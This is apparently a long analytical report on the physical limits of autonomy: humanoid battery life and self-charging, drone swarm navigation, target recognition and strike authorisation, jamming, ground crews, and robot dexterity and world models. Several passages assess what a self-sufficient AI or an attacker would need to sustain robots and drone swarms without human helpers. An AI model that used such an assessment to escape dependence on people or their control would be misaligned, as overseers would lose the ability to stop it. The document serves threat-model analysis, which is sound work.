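Neither study of standing power measures the computer separately. X2-N's 74 watts covers everything that runs while it stands, including its computer, radio and motor electronics, so the computer must use less than that. More capable software needs more power. NVIDIA specifies 40 to 130 watts, depending on workload, for Jetson Thor, a computer it sells for humanoids. The top of that range is about what a whole G1 uses to stand.

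A robot with the G1's battery that draws 300 watts, including 130 for a computer at full power, would run for 84 minutes. If a data centre did most of the computing and the robot's own electronics used only 20 watts for balance and radio, it would run for 133 minutes. The data centre would still use energy, perhaps more than the robot saved, but that energy would come from the grid.

Some of the computing has to stay on the robot. X2-N's walking controller issues a new command every 20 milliseconds, and its joints correct themselves every millisecond. A mobile network can easily take longer than 20 milliseconds to send a message and return an answer, and a robot that waits for the answer may fall. Slower decisions, such as which shelf to go to next, can be made remotely despite the delay. But moving computing off the robot to save energy makes it dependent on a radio link, which an attacker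 would have to keep working while the defenders tried to break it.

### Robots that recharge themselves

In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTECH released a video of its Walker S2 humanoid changing its own battery at a rack. UBTECH said the swap took about three minutes. Boston Dynamics announced in January 2026 that the production version of its Atlas humanoid would also change its own batteries. Figure's humanoid, Figure 03, instead recharges by standing on a pad that sends up to two kilowatts through coils in its feet.

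Even charging doesn't keep a robot away from work for long. By the company's figures, the 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery would take at least 70 minutes to charge and then last about five hours. Five robots could therefore keep four positions filled around the clock, whereas the docked drones in the previous section needed more than two drones per position.

These are company claims, and the video is a staged demonstration. It shows that a robot can change a battery at a rack its maker has set up, but not how often the change fails, or what happens if the rack is empty or the robot runs out of power on the way.

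Factory work is better evidence. Figure reported in November 2025 that its earlier model, Figure 02, had worked ten-hour weekday shifts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading metal parts for more than 1,250 hours in total. Ten hours is longer than the battery lasts, so the robots must have recharged or taken turns. These figures are the company's own and come from a car factory with reliable electricity and staff nearby. They support the claim that short battery life doesn't rule out long shifts, but they are weak evidence of how long robots could work with nobody around.

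### A hard limit or a shortage of sockets?

For a single strike, a humanoid's battery limits how far it can walk, much as a drone's limits how far it can fly. An hour or more of operation is enough for a short attack if something else carries the robot most of the way.

In a **sustained campaign**, the problem is access to electricity. The imaginary fleet of 1,000 robots holding a port needed 12,000 charged batteries a day. If each battery is like a G1's, charging them would take about 5,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly what 170 American homes use in a day. At three minutes each, the battery changes would keep 25 racks constantly busy. A state could manage both, and so could anyone who holds a site with a working grid connection. But the racks are as exposed as drone docks, and if the defenders cut the power, robots that are walking will stop within two hours. A generator would help only while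 someone kept delivering fuel.

**Self-sufficient AI** would need its own electricity supply. A G1 working day and night would use about five kilowatt-hours a day, which three or four ordinary rooftop solar panels could supply in a reasonably sunny place. Keeping the robots charged would therefore be physically fairly easy, but powering the data centres and factories they depend on would be a much bigger job.

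## How much can drone swarms do without people?

Unless it follows a pre-programmed route, even the smallest military drone can take up to six people to control and maintain, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, first published in The Economist. At six people each, a hundred drones would need a staff of six hundred, which only a large organisation could easily find.

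Operating an armed drone swarm involves navigating, coordinating the drones, recognising objects, deciding when to strike, and looking after the drones on the ground. In 2026 software does much of the navigation and some of the coordination and recognition. It can also decide when to strike, although armies usually leave that to a person. It does very little of the work on the ground.

### Navigation

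The pilot of an ordinary first-person-view drone steers it by live video, but software can now take over most of the journey. Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, supplies a system called Pasika ("apiary") that handles a drone's communications, navigation and flight path. According to The Straits Times, the drones find their own way to an area chosen in advance and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until they receive an order to strike targets that the operator has identified. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard says, without giving figures, that Pasika has been very effective against massed assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones to stop.

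People still choose the area and plan the mission, though software may take over some of the planning. In a demonstration by the startup Scout AI, a person entered an order, and a large AI model planned the mission and passed parts of it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and drones. TechSpot reports that the system found its target and destroyed it with an explosive drone. The company chose the conditions, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how well the system would plan against an enemy.

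Autonomous flight isn't fully solved either. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that wants to deploy vast numbers of drones that fly and find targets on their own, still lists navigation without GPS and automatic take-off and landing among its next challenges.

### Coordination

Roboticists use the word "swarm" more strictly than armies do. *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2026) describes groups with no central controller, whose collective behaviour comes entirely from robots interacting with their neighbours. Such groups are hard to design because programmers can write instructions only for the individual robots, and then have to check whether these produce the group behaviour they want. Most experiments take place in controlled settings, which can't reproduce everything a swarm might meet outside.

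Few military systems meet that standard. Robert Tollast's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, argues that today's technology is better described as one operator controlling several machines. Drone light shows don't count as swarms, because someone has programmed every movement beforehand.

Drones can coordinate in very simple ways. The Straits Times explains that Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colours, which show each drone's place in the order of attack. A red drone might go for the most important target and an orange one for the next. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one has missed, the orange drone takes over its target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn, and the drones behind will follow it.

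Swarmer's software, which Ukrainian units use in combat, divides the work more flexibly. A typical group has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the operator sets the zone to search, looks at targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video and orders the attack. The software then uses each bomber's distance to the target, remaining battery power and munitions to determine when that bomber should act. The bombers keep attacking until the software registers the target as destroyed.

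An operator, a planner and a navigator run the mission. Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One (2025) that this used to take nine people. The mission uses three drones, so it still needs one person per drone.

Drone groups tend to be larger the further they are from combat. In the table below, the Swarmer figures come from the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025). Janes reported the British trial. The Saab figure is a claim by the company and the Swedish Army, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Swedish Army's AI drone swarm tech*. The other three come from an August 2026 report in The Times, as summarised for the Russian state news site Vesti by Karpenko (2026) in *Swarms of autonomous AI drones could soon become a mass weapon*.

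| Drones | Who | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Swarmer's usual group | Combat |
| Up to 8 | Swarmer's largest reported group in use | Combat |
| 8 | Applied Intuition UK | Trial with a simulated strike |
| 18 | At least six European companies, with one operator | Tests |
| Up to 25 | Swarmer | Tests |
| Up to 100 | Saab and the Swedish Army, with one operator | Claimed ability, unarmed |
| More than 100 | American contractors | Demonstrations |
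| Up to 500 | The Pentagon's "swarm of swarms" | Concept |

Controlling larger numbers of drones is still an achievement. Tollast recalls a 2007 study that predicted nobody could reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomous systems, but he says a person can control 100 drones today. Many European start-ups developing large swarms are now waiting for armies to place bigger orders, according to RUSI's *Swarming Software's Defence Industrial Implications*.

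*Drone Swarms Go to War* calls swarms a battlefield staple, but Tollast's view that nobody has used them on any meaningful scale in Ukraine seems closer to the truth. Kupriienko claimed more than 70,000 operations with Swarmer's software in 2025, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor later reported a total of more than 100,000 missions since April 2024, but neither figure shows how many involved a group of drones. One officer said their unit had used the swarms more than 100 times.

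Russian military commentators said Ukraine used 300 to 400 drones in strikes over a narrow front on 13 March 2026. The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role, but many separate crews could have produced the same effect.

Radio communication is the main obstacle to larger swarms. The number of pairs of drones that might need to exchange data grows from 300 in a swarm of 25 to 4,950 in a swarm of 100. A mesh network avoids most of this growth because each drone communicates only with its neighbours, which pass its messages on. But the relayed messages all compete for the same airwaves. Early Swarmer missions overloaded their networks, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, mainly because of this problem.

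A swarm that relies on short-range messages can also split into groups that lose contact with each other. Strobel and colleagues warn that these splits may last a long time and leave the groups with inconsistent information. One group might then go after a target that another has already destroyed.

Adding drones to a group doesn't always improve its performance, and crowding can even make it worse, according to *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026). The team also simulated drones that search an area while losing members at random. Parts of the area counted as searched only once their data had reached the base, so findings could be lost if a drone failed on the way back. Letting nearby drones share data during the search changed how the group's success depended on its size. These results all come from simplified models, which the team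 has not tested on real drones.

### The Swedish test

In January 2026 a drone in Sweden picked out a target and struck it without a person approving the choice. BAE Systems Bofors made the low-cost drone, and Scaleout Systems, a Swedish startup, supplied its object-recognition software.

Before the mission, people set its parameters and drew the map that the drone relied on, as Amir (2026) explains in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. Somebody then pressed a button to start the mission. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, detecting possible targets and working out where they were. The software ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, and the drone flew to it and dropped an explosive. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the whole mission took less than 320 seconds, and a pilot stood ready to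 take control throughout.

Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* describes software that selects targets according to the mission's requirements. People had therefore already decided what mattered most, so the ranking involved less judgement than it might seem to.

The drone did all its computing on board and needed no radio link to finish. But this was a demonstration by the system's makers. NATO had not ordered the system, and nobody had used it in combat.

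The drone could do all this with a very narrow understanding of the world. Its software had to tell a few types of object apart from above, estimate their positions and guide the drone to one of them. It didn't need information about what an engineering vehicle is for or whether anyone was inside. A drone in open air has few obstacles to avoid, and on a one-way flight it never has to touch anything gently, whereas a robot walking through a building has to deal with stairs, furniture and door handles.

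### Where recognition fails

People have to supply the examples that recognition software learns from. For a British, American and Australian swarm experiment in 2026, soldiers fed in images of battlefield objects. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* says reliable recognition takes thousands of images, and quotes a drone pilot who calls the work "a mammoth task". The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) reports that the swarms picked out targets in woodland on their own, but doesn't give a success rate.

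Software trained in one place may do badly in another. Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert won't work well in a city. He hopes to solve this by retraining the models on fresh images and sending out several new versions within a day. The drones would then need computers near the front and at least an occasional link to them. He also told TechRadar that weather, vibration and inconsistent data are among the hardest constraints.

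The software may also mistake a decoy for a real target, since it might check only the shape. Trees can hide the features it relies on, and fog, snow or low sun can change how everything looks. If an object resembles nothing in the training images, the software may put it in the nearest familiar category, for example by labelling a combine harvester as an armoured vehicle. Telling friend from enemy is even harder in Ukraine, because both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles.

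There seem to be no public, independent measurements of how often drones make these mistakes in the field. Makers do quote hit rates. According to The Decoder, Lorenz Meier, who runs the American drone-software company Auterion, claimed that AI-controlled drones hit their targets 100 percent of the time when Ukraine first used them, compared with 20 to 40 percent for drones that lose contact with their pilots because of jamming. He didn't expect the perfect rate to last. If his figures were right, one drone with the software would score as many hits as two and a half to five jammed drones without it. But hitting targets that a person has marked doesn't show that a drone can choose targets well by itself.

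When real targets are rare, even a low error rate can make a large share of a drone's detections wrong. As an invented example, suppose its software spots 95 percent of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags one harmless object in 1,000. In a district with two armoured vehicles and 2,000 cars, sheds and tractors, it will flag an average of 1.9 real targets and 2 false ones, so about half of its detections will be wrong. If people limit the search to a field with the same two vehicles and only 50 harmless objects, it will flag an average of 1.9 real targets and 0.05 false ones, so fewer than 3 percent will be wrong. Much of a drone's apparent skill can therefore come from people choosing where it searches.

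A larger swarm wouldn't necessarily fix this. Drones that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so a second drone may confirm the first one's error.

### The decision to strike

In most current systems a person still authorises the attack. In the British trial of April 2026, eight quadcopters took off by themselves. Two scouted ahead while the others tracked targets representing an armoured column. After a human operator gave permission, the swarm carried out a simulated bombing, according to izvestia.kiev.ua, citing the Telegraph. Pilots stood by during the trial, and Janes reports that people would make any decision to use lethal force in a real operation. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026) reports that British companies developed the swarm in four months.

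Auterion (2026) announced a live-explosives test at a military range in Florida that January. One operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, and three drones then flew to three separate targets on their own, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*.

A person's approval may be out of date by the time a drone acts on it. To avoid enemy interference, Swarmer's operator may transmit to the drones only once a minute. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in that time. An order to abort may also arrive too late.

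The machines can work without the approval step, so people keep it by choice. The Swedish test demonstrated this on a range, and one report describes it in combat. A Ukrainian manufacturer says that about two years ago ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays the story from New Scientist. The only evidence for this single test is the manufacturer's word. If it happened as described, the drones hardly had to distinguish targets from anything else, because they were told to destroy whatever they found.

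A United Nations expert group recently concluded that complying with the laws of war requires human judgement and control, Tom's Hardware reports. Governments that accept this will probably keep a person involved, at least formally, but an attacker who doesn't care about the laws of war has much less reason to.

### Jamming and other defences

A jammer drowns radio signals in noise, which can cut a drone off from its pilot, satellite navigation or both. Russian jamming in Ukraine has made drones veer off course or fall from the sky, and many American models couldn't perform there, according to Fortune (2025). One American model, Shield AI's V-BAT surveillance drone, passed rigorous Ukrainian jamming tests after eight months of changes.

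Onboard software makes jamming less effective because a drone that finds its way and its target by camera relies less on radio signals. The drones in a swarm usually still communicate with one another, but over short distances, which Ukrainska Pravda gives as a reason Swarmer's groups are less vulnerable to interference. In open air, radio signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so a message from a drone 50 metres away arrives 10,000 times stronger than an equally powerful one from an operator five kilometres away, and is much harder to jam.

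An attacker who does without the link cannot call off the attack or correct the drone's wrong choices, including those caused by the recognition errors described above. The operator may also never learn what the drone hit.

Guns, missiles and interceptor drones work against drones whether or not they use radio, and drones running Swarmer's software can't take evasive action when someone fires at them. But Tollast warns that an attack by dozens of drones at once could use up much of the ammunition available to stop them.

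Britain has tested a weapon that uses strong radio waves to disrupt the electronics inside a drone, so it also works on drones that can't be jammed. In trials in Wales it defeated more than 100 drones, including two swarms in a single engagement, according to GovConExec's *UK Army Uses Radio Wave Weapon to Neutralize Drone Swarms*. These are official figures from a weapons range. CBS News puts the weapon's maximum reach at about half a mile. One weapon could therefore cover about two square kilometres, which might be enough to protect a power station, but covering all of Greater London would take nearly 800 weapons.

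### The crew on the ground

Software has done the least to replace support crews on the ground. Tollast says each Ukrainian drone operator relies on drivers, engineers, communications and electronic warfare specialists, and people who assemble bombs. He therefore thinks it is misleading to say that drone forces make up less than 5 percent of Ukraine's military.

This also explains why one small drone may need up to six people while three can fly a Swarmer group. The six include people who maintain the drone, while Swarmer's three plan and direct the mission. If one operator could command 100 drones, that would free 99 pilots, but someone would still have to unpack, check, charge and load all 100 drones.

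For a single strike, people do all of that work before the launch. If preparing a drone takes one person ten minutes, a hundred drones take about 17 hours of work, and nobody has to do it again. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian bombers, was a single strike of this kind, using 117 partly autonomous drones.

In a sustained campaign, this work recurs every day. In the earlier example, keeping a hundred drones in position around the clock took more than 5,000 flights a day. At ten minutes of preparation per flight, that is over 830 hours of work a day, or more than 100 people on eight-hour shifts. Docks can recharge the drones, which would greatly reduce the number of people needed, but they can't replace cracked propellers or worn motors.

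Even the 17 hours would be a serious obstacle for an AI with no human helpers, because it would need robots that can open crates, plug in batteries and notice a loose screw.

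## How well do robots understand the world they act in?

To open a crate, a robot has to find the lid, grip it, pull hard enough to free it and notice if it hasn't moved. That takes much more understanding than a drone needs to pick out a target from the air.

Engineers are trying to build this broader understanding with two kinds of neural network. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. A world model predicts the results of possible actions, and a robot can search these predictions for an action that leads to the desired result.

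### How an instruction becomes a movement

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a vision-language-action model that tidies kitchens and bedrooms. They work at Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops software for many makes of robot. Their test robots have a wheeled base and two arms, with a two-fingered gripper on each arm and cameras on the wrists, front and back. If someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen, it repeats these steps:

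1. The software converts the camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints into numbers that the network can process together.
2. The network outputs the next small job in words, such as "pick up the plate".
3. A smaller part of the network, the action expert, produces a short series of movements for that job. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them in several passes until they form a plausible movement.
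4. The motors follow the movements, receiving 50 new targets a second for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels.
5. The cameras take new pictures and the cycle starts again, although the robot picks a new job less often than it picks new movements.

Starting from random numbers helps because people do the same job in different ways. If half the training recordings show an arm passing to the left of a cup and half to the right, the average route goes through the cup. From a random start, the network can produce one route or the other.

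The action expert receives only the small job, not the original instruction, so if the network picks the wrong job in step 2, the arm will carry it out. The system also has no separate check for collisions, so the robot's safety depends on the network producing sensible movements.

Training begins with a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, so it can tell a plate from a drying rack. Engineers then show it recordings of people operating robots by remote control and adjust it until its movements resemble those in the recordings. Only about 400 hours of the recordings came from mobile robots in homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from elsewhere, such as other kinds of robot and the web. Without the web data in training, the robot was much worse at following instructions about kinds of object it had never handled.

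The company's 2026 successor also learns from failures. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) explain in *π0.7* that mixing good and bad recordings would normally teach a network to do something in between. They therefore labelled recordings with their speed, any mistakes and a quality score from one to five. The operator can then ask the robot for fast, top-quality movements without mistakes. A version trained without the labels performed worse on every task in the comparison, with the biggest difference in jobs finished per hour.

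### How a world model chooses an action

Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained a world model at Meta in two stages (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025). In the first, they trained a network to predict hidden parts of videos, using more than a million hours of internet footage. The network predicts a numerical summary of each hidden part instead of every pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as a shift towards learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant.

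Internet videos show how things move, but not what a particular robot's actions will do. The second stage therefore used just under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, at four frames a second. For each frame, a new network received the summary of the picture and the gripper's position and next movement, and had to predict the summary of the following frame. The recordings included failed attempts, which are useful because the network only has to learn what follows from an action.

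To give the robot a task, someone supplies a photograph of the desired result. The software then looks for the action a that makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\lVert P(a, s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$$

Here z is the summary of what the camera sees now, s is the gripper's position, and z_goal is the summary of the photograph. P is the world model's prediction of the summary after the action. The bars mean that the software adds up the entry-by-entry differences between the two lists of numbers.

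The computer predicts the results of 800 random actions, keeps the actions whose predicted results are closest to the photograph, and tests 800 more that resemble them. After ten rounds it sends the best action to the arm, which moves by up to about 13 centimetres. The camera then takes a new picture and the search begins again.

Assran and colleagues tested this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each. They compared it with Octo, an earlier vision-language-action model that they had trained further on the same robot recordings.

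| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

The robot did better at moving a box than at grasping one, perhaps because the team also gave it photographs of two intermediate stages of the move. Without them, it would have had to plan much further ahead. That is hard because each prediction builds on the one before, so errors accumulate, and because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten choices at each step, there are a billion billion possible 18-step plans.

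The method was also slow, taking 16 seconds to compute each action. Moving an object in 18 actions therefore took nearly five minutes of computing. Cosmos, a rival world model that generates video, needed four minutes per action, or over an hour for the same job. The team also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

In another test in the same paper, the model watched videos of someone cooking and had to predict what they would do one second later, from more than 3,500 possible actions. The right answer was among its five best guesses about 40 percent of the time, averaged over the types of action, which was 44 percent better than the previous record. In one failure, the model predicted that the cook would put down a packet of spices, but the packet held tea.

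World models can also help a vision-language-action model. π0.7 uses a small one to generate a picture of what the robot's cameras should show at the end of the current job, and the action expert produces movements to match that picture. In one test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although its training recordings only showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. Ai and colleagues found that the generated pictures were critical to success.

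A robot can also practise inside a world model, which avoids wearing out hardware. The robot's software chooses an action, the world model generates the next picture, and the software responds to it. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates scenes that a person or program can explore for a few minutes. The company has also used a video model to compare versions of Gemini Robotics, its vision-language-action model, and checked the results on real robot arms. But the robot can also learn the world model's mistakes. For example, if wet plates never slip in the generated videos, the robot won't learn to grip them more tightly.

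### Cleaning kitchens they have never seen

Black and colleagues tested their robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put items in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in a sink, with ten trials of each task. Most jobs took two to five minutes. The team scored the share of steps the robot completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50 percent. They report that the robots succeeded consistently in all three homes.

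In another experiment, the researchers trained versions of the model on recordings from between 3 and 104 locations and tested them in mock homes. Performance generally improved with more locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained in the test homes themselves, which suggests that an unfamiliar home was barely a handicap for these chores.

The robot's remaining mistakes show that its understanding was still shallow. It couldn't open drawers with unfamiliar handles. Sometimes its arm blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, or it opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. A person would remember the spill behind their arm, but this model had very little memory. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes, and π0.7 includes it.

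Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 harder tests, using 14 sequences of three to six instructions in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. It followed a high proportion of the instructions, far more than its predecessors did. The researchers also told it to put rubbish in the bin for dirty dishes and dishes in the rubbish bin, the reverse of what it had learned. Earlier models tended to sort the items the usual way anyway, while π0.7 did much better. This is good evidence that it connects words with objects rather than only repeating learned behaviour.

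Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports a test that showed the limits of that ability. A robot told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer completed part of the task after a few false starts but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The team then used the coaching sessions to train the part of the system that chooses each step, and the robot could do the task without help. When they searched the training data for air fryers, they found two of their own recordings in which a robot closed one, plus some from a public collection. The robot therefore needed little earlier experience with air fryers to learn the task, but it did need coaching.

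All these tests come from the company that makes the models. The company also chose the chores, although the homes were real and the comparisons were careful.

### Can a chatbot run a robot?

If general language models could direct robots well, every improvement in chatbots would also improve robots. Black and colleagues tested this by letting GPT-4 choose each small job while their own model controlled the arms. This setup did worse than every other method they compared. Their model did best when it chose the jobs itself, better than when a human expert chose them. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is a poor guide to what current models could do.

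Butter-Bench, a test from the company Andon Labs, is more recent and more independent. In 2025 it had language models steer a robot vacuum cleaner through tasks involved in delivering butter. The best model scored 40 percent, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95 percent. The robot has no hands, so poor manual dexterity can't explain the gap. The models struggled most with planning movements through space and with social understanding. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the 40 percent figure is probably also out of date.

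Anthropic's Project Fetch, also from 2025, tested how much a language model helps people operate a robot. Eight employees who weren't robotics experts formed two teams and tried to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. On the tasks both teams completed, the team that could use Claude, Anthropic's model, took about half as long. This result is more relevant to a human attacker who lacks expertise than to an AI acting alone.

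### Why one good video proves so little

In CSET's primer on physical AI, VerWey calls the gap between demonstrations in controlled settings and millions of affordable robots acting independently "enormous". Much of the gap arises because a robot's maker needs only one success for a video, and a robot that succeeds only one time in five has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

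Long jobs are much less forgiving. If each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the job, a job of n steps succeeds with probability

$$p^n$$

A robot that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time completes a 50-step job about 61 percent of the time, but at 95 percent per step, that falls to about 8 percent.

A robot that notices its errors can do far better. Suppose it notices a share d of its failures and can repeat those steps once, with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability

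$$p + (1-p)\,d\,p$$

For a job of 50 steps, this gives:

| Success per attempt | No retries | Notices half its failures | Notices 80% | Notices all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 26% | 55% | 88% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 90% | 99.5% |

If a robot succeeds 95 percent of the time on each step of a job, noticing every failure and retrying once helps more than raising the success rate to 99 percent without retries. But extra retries soon stop helping. If the robot notices only 80 percent of its failures, it will complete just 59 percent of its jobs even with unlimited retries, because it never retries the failures it misses.

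Two assumptions in the table favor the robot. The first is that it can undo every failure it notices, which is true of a missed grasp but not of a dropped egg. The other is that a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt. If the robot fails to open a drawer because it has never seen a handle like that one, the same movement will probably fail again.

When robots learn by copying people, their small errors can grow. An error can leave the arm in a position that the training recordings never showed, so its next movement is likely to be worse. Recordings of experts may not help much, because experts rarely get into those positions.

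### Practice and remote help

A robot can learn from its own mistakes. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence describe a method for this. The robot attempts a job many times, and people record whether each attempt worked. They sometimes take over by remote control to correct a mistake, which gives the robot's neural network examples of how to recover.

A second network learns to estimate how much longer the job will take from any point. If the estimate rises sharply after a movement, the movement was probably a mistake. The team uses these estimates to label each movement as better or worse than expected, and trains the robot's model on all the labeled movements. When the robot works, the label is set to "better".

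On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number of jobs the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These are long runs for a learned system, but making coffee all day means repeating one short job, which is much easier than doing 50 different things in a row.

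Even if practice halved failures from 5 percent of steps to 2.5 percent, a robot would complete a 50-step job only 28 percent of the time, up from 8 percent. Reaching 99.99 percent success per step would take nine halvings from the original 5 percent. In his debate with Cotra, Lee says that the robotaxi company Waymo had software that handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, but that predicting how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent proved very hard.

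Companies that use robots today pay people to help when the robots fail. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two business partners, Ultra and Weave. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. One worked a full shift with 96.4 percent autonomy, and people took over remotely when it got stuck. If that figure is a share of working time, an eight-hour shift included about 17 minutes of human control. One person could cover at most about 28 such robots, and only if no two needed help at once.

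At that rate, the imaginary fleet of 1,000 robots holding a port would need at least 36 people on duty around the clock, plus its repair crews. The real number would probably be much higher, because defenders would keep changing the port, while a packing station stays much the same from day to day. The defenders would also try to cut the robots' link to their remote helpers.

Weave's robots fold clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's recordings in its model's early training, repeated missed grasps fell by 42 percent and people had to step in half as many times. Practice data from the job itself evidently still makes a big difference. An attacker might struggle to get such data for a building that someone else controls.

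### Bad brains or bad bodies?

Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than hardware does, and she points to self-driving cars, where she thinks software was also the main limit. Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* reports that Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence also think robots are held back by a lack of intelligence rather than by hardware. Hausman and Springenberg sell robot intelligence, and Sequoia has invested in their company, so neither they nor Sequoia are neutral sources.

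Lee's main doubt about hardware is that robots can't yet match the human hand's many touch sensors and precise movements. He says dancing looks hard to people but is fairly easy for robots, because it is just physics. Picking something up without crushing it is harder, because the robot has to apply exactly the right force.

In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the most detailed case that hands matter. His companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots. He now makes wheeled robots for warehouses, so he competes for investment with the humanoid companies he criticises.

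Those companies hope that a network will learn dexterity from enough videos of people using their hands, much as language models learned from text. Brooks thinks this misreads the earlier successes. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models learned from huge amounts of data, but engineers first put that data into a form that preserved what mattered. For speech, they could use decades of work on telephones, which had shown how far a signal could be compressed before listeners stopped understanding it. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, transmit and replay touch, so the videos leave out much of the information people use to control their hands.

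The missing information about touch is considerable. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations when an object begins to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Brooks also describes a laboratory film in which a woman needs seven seconds to take a match from a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

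This film supports Brooks only up to a point. The woman lost the sense he considers central to dexterity, but still lit the match in about half a minute. She could feel with the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice, so a robot without touch would start much further behind. But her example suggests that a delicate job can still be possible without touch, though slow and clumsy. An attacker might tolerate slow, clumsy work more easily than an employer could.

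Brooks also doubts that current methods teach robots the right thing. Most of them link current sensor readings directly to the robot's next action. He thinks people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go, and that robots will need to learn to do both. He calls the idea of humanoids replacing manual workers within decades "pure fantasy thinking", and expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

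Robots may not have to copy human touch. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, points out that self-driving cars make up for the weaknesses of cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A robot hand might likewise combine a pressure sensor with infrared. Researchers are also starting to record better data. Brooks describes an experiment at MIT in which a robot hand is fixed about ten centimetres from a person's own. The person moves the robot hand's fingers and feels some of the force on its joints, while its sensors record what it touches.

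Another reply is that simple grippers can do more than they seem able to. Brooks notes that the two-fingered gripper of the 1960s is still the most common robot hand, because nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry. Yet π0.7, which uses such grippers and takes camera images and joint positions as input, can peel vegetables, slice a courgette, make espresso and replace a bin bag. It can also turn a shirt inside out and make a peanut butter sandwich. Both tasks come from a set of challenges related to the "humanoid Olympics", which Brooks cited in September 2025 as a measure of how far robots had to go.

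That is impressive progress in seven months, but it doesn't settle Brooks's main complaint, which is that robots don't carry dexterity over to new tasks. π0.7 had seen the vegetable, coffee and sandwich tasks in training. Brooks had already explained that folding laundry is easier than it looks, because the robot can see whether its grip is good and a precision of one to three centimetres is enough. Anyone could also easily write another list of fifteen tasks.

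One way to separate the two explanations is to have a person control the robot remotely. If the person can do a job through the robot's cameras and grippers but the software can't, the problem is the software. If neither can, the problem is probably the body or the controls. Ai and colleagues ran something close to this test with two heavy industrial arms that neither the software, π0.7, nor the operators had ever used to fold shirts. The ten operators had an average of 375 hours of experience with remote-controlled robots. Helped by pictures from its world model, π0.7 did as well as the operators did on their first attempts.

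On this job, the software matched skilled people using the same equipment. The company says the arms are hard to control and their grippers fairly imprecise, which supports Lee's view that bodies matter. But the operators might have improved with practice, and the test covered only one kind of work. With the air fryer, the robot succeeded once a person told it what to do next, so its body was good enough and the problem was planning. Cotra and Lee could therefore each be right about different jobs.

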